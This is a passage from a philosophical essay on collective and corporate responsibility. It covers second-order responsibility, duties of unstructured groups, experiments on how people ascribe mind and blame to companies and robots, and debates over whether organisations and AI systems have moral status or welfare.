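If A holds back and B dumps, no factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live. A couldn't control the others, B couldn't control C, and by C's turn it was too late. This leaves a responsibility gap, where nobody is accountable. But if B had held back, C would have been clearly responsible for any deaths, so B is responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this *second-order responsibility*. Their everyday example is a conference chair who forgets to assign a reviewer to a paper. No reviewer has failed to do the job, but the chair is responsible for there being no reviewer to blame.

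They prove that if *n* agents each act once, and some combination of their choices could have avoided the harm, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*. The argument works backward from the last agent. She is responsible for any harm she could still have prevented, so if there is a gap, the harm was already certain before her turn. The agent before her is then the last one who could have kept the group out of the gap, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first agent.

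Checking whether a lower order is enough can be very hard. Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether responsibility up to order *d* closes every gap is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete. Each extra order adds two layers to the question, one "for every choice" and one "there is a choice".

The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by working together. If A holds back while B and C both dump, that group is B and C. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then each blame the other, whereas under their own method only B is to blame. But C also dumped 20 kg of poison, and it escapes blame only because the fish were already doomed. The NESS test would include C as well, since C's waste was enough to kill the fish by itself. Judging people only by what they could have prevented is too lenient on those who join in late.

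Their theorem also fails when people act at the same time. If two factories each with 20 kg choose simultaneously, neither can ensure that the fish live, or that the other will be answerable if they die. People in a large company often make decisions at the same time, and the same people act again and again. Still, second-order responsibility describes one of the ferry managers' failures well. If they had given one officer a clear duty to check the doors and a light to check them by, we would know whom to blame when a ship sailed with its doors open.

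### Groups with no procedure

People also blame groups that have no managers or rules. If strangers on a beach watch a swimmer drown, we might say they should have saved her. Stephanie Collins argues that only moral agents can have duties, and that an unstructured group is not an agent because it cannot make decisions. On her view, each stranger has a duty to act, in response to what the others do, with the aim of getting the swimmer out. "They ought to save her" is shorthand for these individual duties, and ascribing a single duty to the group would be a category error. This is the summary view, and it excuses none of the strangers.

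Collins argues that babies and dogs have no duties because they cannot decide to do something for the reasons that make it a duty, and that the same is true of a crowd. Her standard for a group that can decide is low enough that friends who talk until they agree on a route down a mountain would meet it.

One reply uses an example in which Ben and Laura see a man drowning and cannot communicate with each other. They have the best chance of saving him if they both swim out, and a reasonable chance if they both try to call for help, which might require, for example, Ben's phone and a number that Laura knows. If one swims and the other tries to call, he will drown. If each asks only "What should I do?", the answer is to do whatever the other does, which doesn't help either of them decide. But if they ask "What should we do?", the answer is obviously to swim. Defenders of group duties take this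 as a sign that Ben and Laura can have a duty together.

Collins answers that someone can work out what her dog ought to do from the dog's point of view without this giving the dog a duty. She thinks Ben and Laura can each reason as individuals, provided each presumes that the other will do their part in the plan they both know to be best. That presumption largely replaces the "we" in the other account, so the two sides may disagree less about how Ben and Laura should think than about who has the duty.

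In *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, Knudsen (2025) proposes another way an unstructured group can be accountable. He argues that to answer to someone's demands, one must be able to sympathise with her, act on that sympathy, and judge one's own conduct through feelings such as guilt. He thinks people without any decision procedure can have these capacities jointly, in a different way from how each has them alone. One standard case he mentions is a carriage of train passengers who could together overpower some bullies.

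Even if Knudsen is right, a passenger can't shift the blame to the group, because the group is just the passengers. She may have her own excuse, for example that she stood up and called for help but nobody moved. But that excuse depends on what she did and would be equally good on Collins's view.

### What changes when the company has to answer

For an organised group, the practical test is what anyone should do differently if the group is to blame as well as its members. After the *Herald* sank, the most obvious difference was that the ferry company, unlike an assistant boatswain, could compensate the families of 193 people. List also mentions fines and restrictions on a company's licence to operate, which he compares to taking away some of a person's liberties. But fines reduce the wealth of shareholders who may have done nothing wrong. And the law can make an employer pay for an employee's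 mistake without judging the employer to be at fault, so the need for compensation does not by itself give us much reason to blame the company.

The case for blaming the company is stronger when we ask what needs to be reformed. Replacing the three seamen would have left the next captain just as unable to see his bow doors. Someone had to change the orders and install the lights across the fleet, and a court that can tell the company to do this does not first have to find the right manager.

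It also matters who apologises. Knudsen notes that someone who demands an apology from a company may appreciate apologies from its employees, but these don't fully meet her demand. To meet it fully, the company has to respond through its own way of making decisions. Such an apology can also commit people who join later. The ferry company had a new name by the time of the trial, and any of its directors could have retired, but it would still have had duties to the bereaved families.

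In other cases blaming the group does no good. If a firm's only owner makes all its decisions, he must pay, apologise and change his ways whether we blame him or the firm. If an inspector forges a test record despite sensible rules and careful checks, blaming the valve maker gives the managers nothing to correct. And if an owner set up a company without assets or staff so that it would take the blame for him, holding it responsible in his place gives him what he wanted, and the victims should seek redress from him instead.

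## What people infer when a company or machine is called an agent

A juror may accept that a company's guilt does not reduce its managers' guilt, and still go easier on the managers once she has blamed the company. The psychological version of the worry predicts mistakes like this. People might also credit a company with feelings and moral claims as well as thoughts, or overlook the people who act for it. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly by asking people to rate sentences and short stories.

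### Thoughts without feelings

In a 2008 study, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated the test with 51 students in Pittsburgh. Six of the sentences show the pattern:

| Acme... | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
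|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| has just decided to adopt a new marketing plan | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| is getting depressed | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 | 1.6 |

If people thought of any company with intentions as a person, they should not find it so odd to say that the company is in pain. The ratings therefore count against the idea that people who hear a company described as having thoughts automatically infer that it has feelings. But the ratings measure only how natural a sentence sounds. Someone can find "Acme intends to release a new product" natural without believing that Acme literally intends anything.

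Knobe and Prinz explained the pattern by supposing that people have a concept of conscious experience and refuse to apply it to companies. Sytsma and Machery offer the simpler explanation that a company can't smile, laugh or do the other things we associate with joy. They asked 22 other students to rate sentences about Acme's behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" scored 6.7 and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. We can explain the second sentence's low score without supposing that people have a concept of conscious experience.

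Knobe and Prinz also found that people gave 5.3 to "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" but only 1.9 to "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". The word "feeling" may not explain the gap, because only the first sentence mentions what Acme is upset about. When Sytsma and Machery moved the mention of the ruling to the "feeling" sentence, the order reversed. "Feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" scored 3.9 and plain "upset" scored 3.0, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

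Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, compared sentences about groups with matching sentences about individuals, such as "McDonalds is feeling upset" and "Donald is feeling upset", in a study of about sixty people. Adding a context changed the ratings for groups but not for individuals, and people treated sentences with and without "feeling" alike. So people's reluctance to ascribe feelings to companies varies with context. Readers may see nothing odd in a headline that says a housing authority is "feeling angry about the foreclosures", although they would object to one that says it is in pain.

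### Whether members lose what the group gains

The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, including the US Marine Corps and all Facebook users, on how much the group has a mind of its own and how much its average member does. The groups that scored higher for mind tended to have members who scored lower (a correlation of −0.60). This compares groups with one another, so it doesn't show whether people who see more mind in McDonald's also see less in its staff.

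Waytz and Young then ran an experiment in which 62 people read about student clubs. Some clubs sounded close-knit, like a drama club whose members all came from one town and shared a house. Others sounded loose, with members from around the world who lived all over the city. The ratings ran from 1 to 7:

| | Close-knit clubs | Loose clubs |
|---|---|---|
| The club has a mind | 4.48 | 3.15 |
| The average member has a mind | 5.43 | 6.05 |
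| The club is responsible for what it does | 5.16 | 3.89 |
| The average member is responsible for what the club does | 4.49 | 3.38 |
| The average member is responsible for her own acts | 5.87 | 6.04 |

People saw more mind in close-knit clubs than in looser ones and less in their members, though they still thought the members had more mind than the club. Yet they held members of close-knit clubs more responsible for what the club did, and about as responsible for their own acts as members of looser clubs. This is contrary to the worry that members lose responsibility as the club gains it.

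In another experiment, 25 people watched animated fish and did hold members of a coordinated group less responsible for their own acts. A fish in a coordinated shoal scored 2.80 for responsibility, against 5.44 for one in a disorderly group. But it is easier to imagine that a fish in a shoal is just following the others than to imagine this of a purchasing manager who leaves a report unopened.

The club experiment suggests that blame may spread too widely among a group's members, whereas the danger in step 2 was that it would be lifted from them. If people hold the average member more responsible because the group seems united, they may blame a packer who believed a false safety label along with the reviewers who approved a dangerous valve, which would also blur a morally important distinction.

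Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, tested the trade-off with 117 students in Tokyo. Each student read about a university club and a food manufacturer, either both described as close-knit or both as loose, and rated the groups and their members on 22 mental capacities. The researchers distinguished *agency*, which here means the capacity to plan and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel.

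The trade-off appeared for agency but not for experience. Students credited close-knit groups with more feeling than loose ones, though still only about 3 on a 5-point scale, and credited the members of close-knit groups with no less feeling than the members of loose ones. Even for agency, the reduction for members was clear only in the club. In the company it was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Companies are the main concern here, so this is weak support for the idea that seeing a mind in a company leads people to see less of one in its staff. Tanibe and colleagues did not ask about blame.

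Both experiments also varied how closely the members were connected, not whether anyone called the group an agent. *The paradox of group mind* proposes that wording matters by itself, because "a group of people" may seem to have little mind, while "people in a group" may seem to have as much as an individual. If that is right, a reporter could keep readers thinking about the staff by writing "the people at the valve company" instead of "the valve company". It would still be unclear whether readers then blamed the staff any differently.

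### A person, a company and a robot in the same case

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared blame directly. They recruited 614 people in the United States through an online platform and kept the 513 who passed their checks. Each person read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages the potato fields of a farming company called Shill & Co. and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differed in three ways:

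- Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company (Jarvis Ltd.) or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can take his own decisions".
- Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not.
- Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. They blamed the company about as much as the employee in all four situations, although Stuart and Kneer had expected them to blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least.

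What Jarvis knew affected people's moral ratings far more than the type of agent Jarvis was. For blame, partial eta squared was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.038 for the type of agent. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The type of agent made no significant difference overall to ratings of wrongness.

People were also as ready to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that the employee did. Stuart and Kneer offered weaker phrases, such as "had information", in case participants meant "knew" only figuratively when they said it of the robot. The choice of phrase made no more difference for the robot than for the employee or the company. That fits the psychological worry, since people didn't treat the robot's mental states as less than real when given the chance. The story may have encouraged them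 to see the robot as having a mind by giving it a human name and calling it "he".

When people fell ill, however, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed it less than they blamed the robot whose fertiliser had harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*, and suggest that when someone has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, serious harm makes people less willing to let a machine take the blame, which is the opposite of what step 2 predicts. But the difference between the two robot cases was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), so the effect needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

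Stuart and Kneer asked participants about blame for the robot, Jarvis, but not for Shill & Co., which put it in charge of its fields, or for whoever built it. A participant who gave the robot 5 out of 7 might have given its maker 7 or 1, so the ratings can't show whether blaming a robot leads people to blame the company or the maker less.

The study also records attitudes from before chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely used, and other research has given different results. Stuart and Kneer cite work by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed robots more than humans for certain decisions that led to harm, but they could not confirm this in the case they tested.

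### AI products beside animals and companies

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked about AI products that people might have encountered. Each of the 975 participants, all US residents, rated 13 of 26 entities after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description. Fourteen of the entities were AI systems, and the others included a rock, a river, several animals, a corporation and an adult human.

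Participants answered two questions about each of four qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. For moral agency, the questions were how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, meaning the status of a moral patient, they were how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how far it deserves moral concern. Ladak and colleagues summarise the results roughly as follows:

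| | AI systems | Corporation | River | Animals | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting | Low to medium | High | Very low | Medium to high | Medium to very high |
| Feeling | Very low to low | Low | Very low | Medium to very high | Very high |
| Moral agency | Low to medium | Very high | Very low | Low to medium | Medium to very high |
| Moral patiency | Low | Medium | High | High to very high | Very high |

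Participants rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car highest in moral agency among the AI systems, at 54.58, level with a chimpanzee. The Roomba vacuum cleaner was lowest, at 23.20, while an adult human scored 94.28. The corporation scored well above every AI system. For moral patiency, the highest AI score was 35.92, for a robot puppy called Jennie, which still ranked below an ant. So these participants were much more willing to hold an AI system responsible than to think they owed it anything. This gives little support to step 3 for the products of that time.

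Participants gave the river a high score for moral patiency although they thought it could neither act nor feel. Some may value rivers for their own sake, but others may have been thinking of the people and animals that depend on the water. Similarly, someone can think it wrong to ruin a company because its workers would lose their jobs, so the corporation's medium score doesn't show that people think they owe it anything for its own sake.

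The moral agency scores have a similar problem. A participant who says that a self-driving car should be held responsible for a bad outcome may partly mean that Tesla should be. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't fully separate an AI system from its owners, operators and developers, although a supplementary analysis suggested that this overlap was unlikely to explain the results.

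### Whether the description itself moves blame

Ladak and colleagues also estimated that, among the AI systems, a score 10 points higher for planning and acting went with a score about 2.8 points higher for moral agency, compared with 2.6 points for feeling. Together, the two ratings accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems for planning and acting but scored higher than only two of them for moral agency. The self-driving car may have scored higher for moral agency because a car can kill someone.

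These are correlations, so they don't show that describing a system as more of an agent makes people hold it more responsible. Earlier studies that Ladak and colleagues review come closer to showing this. In one, people held a crime-prediction system more responsible when it was more autonomous. In another, people were more willing to punish robots that seemed more human, because they credited those robots with more thought and language.

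A description that increases blame for a machine may not reduce blame for its maker. Ladak and colleagues warn that responsibility could be deflected from developers, but they did not measure how much blame developers received. To test this, researchers could describe the same accident to all participants, telling half that the car "decided" to overtake and the other half that its software "triggered" the manoeuvre. Participants would then rate how much blame the car, its owner and its manufacturer each deserve, on separate scales. If they had to divide 100 points of blame instead, giving more to the car would mean giving less to someone else, so the method itself would create the trade-off researchers were trying to detect.

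The car's abilities would also have to be the same in both versions. If one group hears that the car drives itself and the other that it needs constant supervision, the first group may blame the owner less because she had less chance to prevent the accident. That could be a sensible judgement about control rather than a confusion caused by the word "decided".

It is also unclear how well such ratings predict what people do. No participant in these experiments had to fine a company, return a product or decide whether to sue. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that consumers may be more willing to boycott a company that seems close-knit, but they call this speculation. They also cite Tang and Gray's finding that people get more satisfaction from punishing an organisation that they think can feel.

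A vignette could exaggerate the effect of a description because participants know almost nothing else about the case, whereas a juror may have heard weeks of evidence about who opened which report. But the juror may also have read for years about what the company knew and wanted, and an experiment that takes a few minutes can't reproduce that exposure.

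## Whether group agents have moral status

Survey ratings can't show whether anyone owes a company something for its own sake. According to step 3 of the argument, the valve maker gains claims on other people once we call it an agent. Lovett and Riedener give four invented cases in which ordinary moral judgement seems to support some such claims but not others. One is Goldman Sachs's request for the vote. In another, a lawyer for Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly, argues that the courts may not break up his client because it has a right to life. Both claims seem absurd. In the third case, you promise the University of Oxford that you will set up a graduate programme by October, but go on holiday instead. The university seems right to complain that you wronged it. In the fourth, you had a happy childhood in the Galveston Orphans Home and became a successful lawyer. If the home later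 runs short of money, you seem to owe it some help out of gratitude.

### Members, organisations or both

Lovett and Riedener think that what we seem to owe an organisation can't always be explained as something we owe to one or more of its members. The carers who raised you may all have left, but you still seem to owe something to the home. The carers may not have a claim on your gratitude anyway, since people usually earn gratitude by doing more than their duty, and the carers may just have done their jobs. The administrator who accepted your promise to Oxford did so on the university's behalf, so you promised her nothing. Restocking the professors' private wine collections wouldn't make up for the missing programme.

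We could instead ignore the members and look for a feature of organisations that gives them exactly the claims they seem to have. Whether this works depends on where moral claims come from:

| Source of moral claims | Would organisations have claims to promises and gratitude? | Would they have claims to the vote and to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare, if organisations have it | Yes | Yes |
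| Welfare, if organisations lack it | No | No |
| Agency for promises and gratitude, welfare for the vote and survival, if organisations have only agency | Yes | No |

If all moral claims come from agency, Goldman Sachs has a good case for getting the vote, because not having it restricts what the bank can do. Someone who holds this theory can say that we don't owe dogs the vote because they can't use it, but that doesn't rule out a bank, which could. Only the last row matches our judgements, and Lovett and Riedener find it arbitrary, because if breaking a promise to someone fails to respect her agency, then killing her surely does too. They admit that they have not examined every theory on which claims have two sources, so one might still work.

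### An interest in what groups do

Lovett and Riedener's own explanation combines features of organisations with the interests of individuals. They start from an *interest theory* of claims, on which you have a claim that I do something if my doing it would make your life go better, your interest in it is legitimate, and that interest is much weightier than the opposing legitimate interests. They assume that organisations are not conscious and so have no welfare, and therefore no claims of their own. But people have an interest in doing things well together, and especially in taking part in successful group agency. No single person could care for thousands of orphans over a century, as an organisation can. Lovett and Riedener think that having a part in something so impressive is good for people as long as they take part willingly, so an enslaved chef gains nothing from the restaurant's success.

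This explains why it would be wrong to break your promise to Oxford. If the university can't rely on what people promise it, its staff can achieve less through it, from the administrator who took your promise to a lecturer who joined last week. This also explains why you should compensate the university rather than pay its staff, since they lost a share in a working institution.

The orphanage's staff always have an interest in receiving your money, but normally your interest in keeping it counts against theirs. Lovett and Riedener argue that when something valuable has benefited you because of what makes it valuable, you ought to want it to do well. Your reluctance to help the orphanage is therefore not a legitimate interest, so nothing outweighs the staff's interest.

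In the other two cases, individual interests support the opposite conclusion. An executive at Goldman Sachs might like her bank to have a vote, but everyone else has a strong interest in her not getting that extra influence. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in keeping Standard Oil together, but that interest was weaker than those of the customers the company overcharged and the competitors it drove out of business.

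So we should often treat organisations as if they had claims, although only people have them. Lovett and Riedener also apply this to states. They conclude that citizens of a democracy can owe it to one another to keep their promises to the state. They think subjects of an autocracy mostly don't owe each other this, because most take part in the state's actions unwillingly or not at all, and those who take part willingly help to violate other people's right to govern themselves.

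The account explains well why our obligations to an organisation persist when its staff change, but we may be able to explain this without the interest in group agency. Suppose the valve maker's employees all dislike the work and stay only for the wages. Lovett and Riedener say that employees typically take part willingly, because they can leave, but also that people benefit from taking part only if they endorse it, which these employees probably do not. Yet a customer who breaks a contract with the firm still seems to do wrong, and we can explain this by the employees' interest in being paid and the owners' interest in their money. Whoever holds the jobs and shares next will have these more ordinary interests too. Lovett and Riedener accept that such interests matter, but think that our conduct affects the interest in group agency most directly.

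### Feelings that belong to a role

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins argues that groups have a few rights of their own. She calls a right *fundamental* if we can justify it without appealing to anyone else's rights or interests. A company's right to buy property is not fundamental if we grant it only because it is useful to people.

Collins begins with blame. She thinks complex machines could satisfy List and Pettit's conditions for blameworthiness, but blaming them would make no sense because they can't feel remorse. So if a company can deserve blame, it must be capable of something like feeling, and she thinks it gets this capacity from its members.

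A lecturer whose university drops in the international rankings may feel humiliated at work even if she privately cares nothing about rankings, because the university's culture expects it of her. Collins says that the university itself is humiliated if a member has this feeling within her role, because of her role and while performing it, and sees things from the university's point of view. The lecturer feels the humiliation, but it comes from the university's concern about rankings. If the humiliation gives rise to a right not to be gratuitously shamed, the right belongs to the university.

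Collins limits the range of such rights. A lecturer's hunger does not belong to the university, because no role requires her to be hungry. Group emotions also do not justify a right to vote, which Collins thinks usually rests on the dignity and equal worth of human beings. She also finds it plausible that individuals' rights always take priority over groups' rights.

One might object that Collins has counted a single feeling twice. Only the lecturer feels anything when the university is humiliated, just as only one person speaks when a spokesperson makes a statement for a company. Collins agrees that there is only one feeling, but she says an emotion also includes attitudes, and in this case the attitudes are the university's. The lecturer, considered apart from her job, therefore doesn't have the emotion and can't hold a right based on it.

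This may settle whose emotion it is, but it leaves open who holds the right. Shaming seems bad mainly because of how it feels, and the lecturer feels it, whether or not she would have felt it in another job. If a pill spared her the feeling while the university still officially regretted its ranking, it is hard to see what the right would still protect.

### What agency can and cannot settle

*The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* shows that a critic can reject step 3 without denying that companies are agents. The paper lets explanatory power decide whether organisations are persons distinct from their members, and it assumes that anything we rightly treat as an agent for explanatory purposes has a good of its own. It still concludes that only individual human beings have rights and duties. So an organisation might be a person for the purposes of social science, and might do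 well or badly, and we would still owe it nothing for its own sake. The paper's conclusion is too narrow if we owe anything to dogs. But if we extend it to individual animals, we need some reason why dogs count and companies don't.

Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, say that such reasons must come from a moral theory. They argue that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for having moral claims. A moral theory could, for example, give a linguistic minority a claim to schools in its own language even though the minority cannot make decisions as a group. Another theory could count the valve maker as an agent but give it no claims.

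This means we can't infer directly from a firm's being an agent that it has rights. Companies may still have moral claims, because one possible moral theory says that every agent deserves respect. Anyone who accepts that theory has to respect the valve maker too.

*Zombies Incorporated* uses our judgements about companies to test theories of what companies are. It argues that we owe an important type of moral concern to anything with the same kind of psychology as a human being. We don't owe companies that concern, so they are not agents with that kind of psychology. The paper reports that John Hasnas drew a more cautious conclusion from a similar argument. He argued that if Pettit is right about group agents, and if everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them, then companies should have the vote. Hasnas left open whether this refutes Pettit or gives us a reason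 to change who can vote.

The argument in *Zombies Incorporated* is compatible with a modest claim that companies are agents. A company could meet List's definition of an agent without having a mind like a human's. The paper attributes this difference to experience. Companies have none, so they are at best morally "notable", which means our own interests may determine how we treat them.

### Could a company be conscious?

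List and Pettit wanted to hold companies responsible without giving them the same rights as people. In *The normative standing of group agents*, Briggs (2012) objected to their views about the value of giving groups legal rights and responsibilities. A central objection was that List and Pettit defined agency the same way for people and groups, so they seemed to have no basis for treating the two unequally.

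List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, answers this criticism by appealing to consciousness. He separates awareness from experience. An organisation is aware of a fact if it has registered the fact and can report and act on it, as the FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence. In this sense a university can even be asleep, when its offices close for the holidays and it responds only to something as serious as a scandal. Experience is subjective feeling, such as how a headache feels to the person who has it. List thinks it is much less clear whether a group could have experiences, so he looks for a theory that says which systems have them.

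He relies on *integrated information theory*, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, which says that a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. To measure this, we divide the system into two parts, A and B. We fix the present state of A, choose the state of B at random, and ask how uncertain the next state of A is. The answer, in bits, is EI(B→A). We then do the same the other way round and add the results:

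EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

The theory looks for the division where this sum is smallest in relation to the size of the smaller part. The sum at that weakest point is the system's integrated information, Φ. (There are several versions of Φ, and List uses a simplified one.)

Suppose a system consists of two switches, and at each step each takes the other's previous position. If we fix the first switch and set the second at random, the first is equally likely to take either position next, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in reverse, so Φ is 2. If each switch instead reversed its own position, Φ would be 0. Now suppose a thousand switches form a ring, each copying its neighbour on the left, and we cut the ring into two halves. Only one switch in each half copies a switch in the other half, so Φ is still 2. A large system therefore has no higher Φ than a tiny one if it can be cut into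 two parts that pass little information between them.

List thinks that real organisations are only loosely integrated. Large ones consist of fairly self-contained units, so the valve maker's factory might carry on much as before if the messages from its sales office became random. A board of directors is more tightly connected, but if some directors began to behave randomly, the others could still respond sensibly and keep it working to some extent. Much of the thinking in any group also happens inside its members' heads rather than in the connections between them. List concludes that Φ for an organisation would be above zero but far below that of a mouse's brain. He adds that according to the theory's "exclusion postulate", only the most integrated level of a system is conscious. Since each member's brain is presumably more integrated than the company, the company would not be conscious.

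Eric Schwitzgebel argues, to the contrary, that if consciousness is a material process, the United States is probably conscious, because it processes information in a massively integrated way. He also rejects the exclusion postulate. List replies that the United States is integrated in an ordinary sense but not in the sense that Φ measures. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, since a group could in principle be integrated enough. List accepts that a science-fiction group might be, so the two positions may differ less than they seem to on existing companies.

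List is fairly clear about how much depends on the theory. He doesn't need high Φ to be sufficient for consciousness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that does nothing but a mechanical calculation and yet has a very high Φ, but this is no objection to List, who needs only the claim that nothing can be very conscious without high Φ. If that claim is false, however, his argument fails, and some of the other theories he discusses give different results:

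| What consciousness depends on | Could a company be conscious? | List's doubt about the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Being an agent | Yes | It may make simple robots conscious too |
| Having thoughts about one's own mental states | Yes, if it is organised to have them | It may exclude most animals |
| Having a living brain like a mammal's | No | It doesn't say what matters about brains |
| Having a "global workspace" that shares information across the system | Yes, if it has one | It may explain only awareness |
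| Integrated information | Hardly or not at all | It is still controversial |

Nobody has calculated Φ for a company either. Doing so would require a complete diagram of how its parts affect one another, and Aaronson suspects that the calculation itself would be too hard for large systems. So List's three reasons support only an informed guess. He calls his argument tentative and concludes that if moral status requires consciousness and companies have almost none, we should give them only those rights that serve individuals. A right to make contracts easily meets this standard, while an unlimited right to free speech may not.

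### Welfare without experience

List's conclusion also requires the premise that only conscious beings matter for their own sake, which some philosophers who write about AI reject. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit describes a 2025 paper in which Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that AI systems can have welfare without being conscious. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that your desires are satisfied, and on another, to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as knowledge and achievement. Neither theory mentions feelings, so if an AI system has desires or achieves things, it seems that its life can go well or badly too.

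The valve maker can use the same argument:

1. Anything with desires is better off when they are satisfied and worse off when they are frustrated.
2. A desire is a state that sets a goal and guides action towards it, whether or not it involves any feeling.
3. Anything that can be better or worse off has at least some moral status.
4. The valve maker wants the shipyard's contract and adjusts its bids to win it.
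5. So losing the contract is bad for the valve maker itself, and the valve maker has some moral status.

Someone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject a premise or say what an AI system has that a company lacks. The main options treat the two as follows:

| What welfare or moral status requires | A well-organised company | An AI system with no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | Qualifies | Qualifies, if it has desires |
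| Autonomy | May qualify | May qualify |
| Consciousness in the thing itself or in some part of it | May qualify | Does not qualify |
| Consciousness in the thing itself | Does not qualify, if List is right | Does not qualify |

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, defends the view that companies have welfare. On his view, organised groups have goals and projects, and these are desires or close enough to them. Groups can also achieve things, and perhaps know things, so they also have welfare on most theories that define it as a list of goods. He points out that we already seem to distinguish a company's welfare from its members'. Suppose the valve maker raises wages and dividends for no good reason. All its employees and shareholders are better off, but we might say the decision was bad for the company.

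The example helps Takahashi less than it first appears to. Lovett and Riedener would say that a company has interests only in the sense that a plant has an interest in good light, and overwatering can be bad for a cactus without wronging it. If the company's welfare did matter morally, the pay rise would have a victim even though every person involved had gained. People would also have a moral reason to sacrifice their own interests to the corporation's, which Velasquez feared they would come to do. Takahashi is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. According to *Zombies Incorporated*, Kenneth Silver has defended the bolder view that corporations are moral patients as well as moral agents, though he adds that they may not deserve many of the rights that people value.

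Other philosophers think desires are not enough for moral status. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give something moral status even if it has no welfare. A thermostat would not meet this condition, and a firm whose staff follow an old instruction that nobody reviews probably wouldn't either. But a company that regularly examines and revises its own aims may be as autonomous as any AI system. Collins notes that groups seem capable of the kind of autonomy that Kantians value, and that philosophers have tended to take this as a reason to reject the Kantian view of rights. Mogensen also points to plausible theories on which autonomy requires consciousness, so that nothing without experience could meet the condition.

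The worker-owned company in Pettit's example can be committed to a sacrifice that every worker opposes, which counts against the view that a company's desires are not really its own because they come from the people who own and run it. An AI system's goals also come from other people, both those who trained it and those who give it tasks. If coming from other people disqualifies the valve maker's desires, it is hard to see why the AI system's should count.

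Takahashi suggests that something can have welfare only if it is conscious or has a part that has welfare. Companies meet this condition because their members have welfare, but an AI system with no conscious parts doesn't. He supports the condition with the case of Ian, who lives for 75 years but is conscious for only 15, in three periods separated by long vegetative states. We can say that Ian had an unfortunate life, though it is unclear whether Ian, considered over his whole life, has the capacity for consciousness. Takahashi concludes that it is enough for some periods of Ian's life to have this capacity, and suggests that it may likewise be enough for a company's members to have it.

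Ian's case has a simpler explanation. He is a single subject who was conscious at some times and not at others, so the happy years and the lost years all belong to him. A company is never conscious, and when one of its employees is happy, it doesn't follow that the company is. Takahashi says that his condition is only necessary, so it doesn't establish that any company has welfare. He relies on his argument about desires to establish that.

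The remaining option is to reject premise 1 or 2 and say that nothing can be good or bad for something that never experiences anything. Veit takes this position about AI, and Takahashi reports that Andrew Lee denied in 2025 that corporations have well-being. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* gives the most intuitive reason. If a chess engine loses a game without experiencing the loss, it is unclear what the harm is. Similarly, once we have counted the lost wages, the lost profits and the sales team's disappointment, we can ask what further harm there is to the valve maker itself.

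Takahashi objects that most philosophers who study well-being think that things other than experience can affect it. They think, for example, that being deceived by a friend can be bad for you even if you never find out. But this doesn't show that a thing without any experience can have welfare, since unfelt harms may be possible only for beings that feel something at other times. Lovett and Riedener suggest a view of this kind, on which friendships and projects benefit you only if you endorse them, meaning that you feel positively towards them. Takahashi rightly complains that they assume this without arguing for it.

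A more radical reason to care about unfelt desires is that consciousness may not exist. A commenter on *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* says that this possibility is the main motivation for the view that preferences can matter without consciousness. If nobody is conscious, then either people don't matter or something else makes them matter, and preferences are an obvious candidate. But this argument depends on the disputed claim that humans aren't conscious. If we accept that claim, we can't say that our preferences count for more than the valve maker's because we feel ours.

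## Legal personhood without moral personhood

A court can let the valve maker sue a steel supplier without deciding whether the firm's desires matter for their own sake. Legislators and judges only have to decide who may bring a claim.

### Rights and duties in separate pieces

Legal scholars usually define a legal person as a holder of rights or duties, a definition they call the *orthodox theory*. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) takes the classic statement of this theory from a 1909 book by John Chipman Gray, who thought that having either was enough. Gray discussed gods and animals as persons in legal systems that had given them rights or duties.

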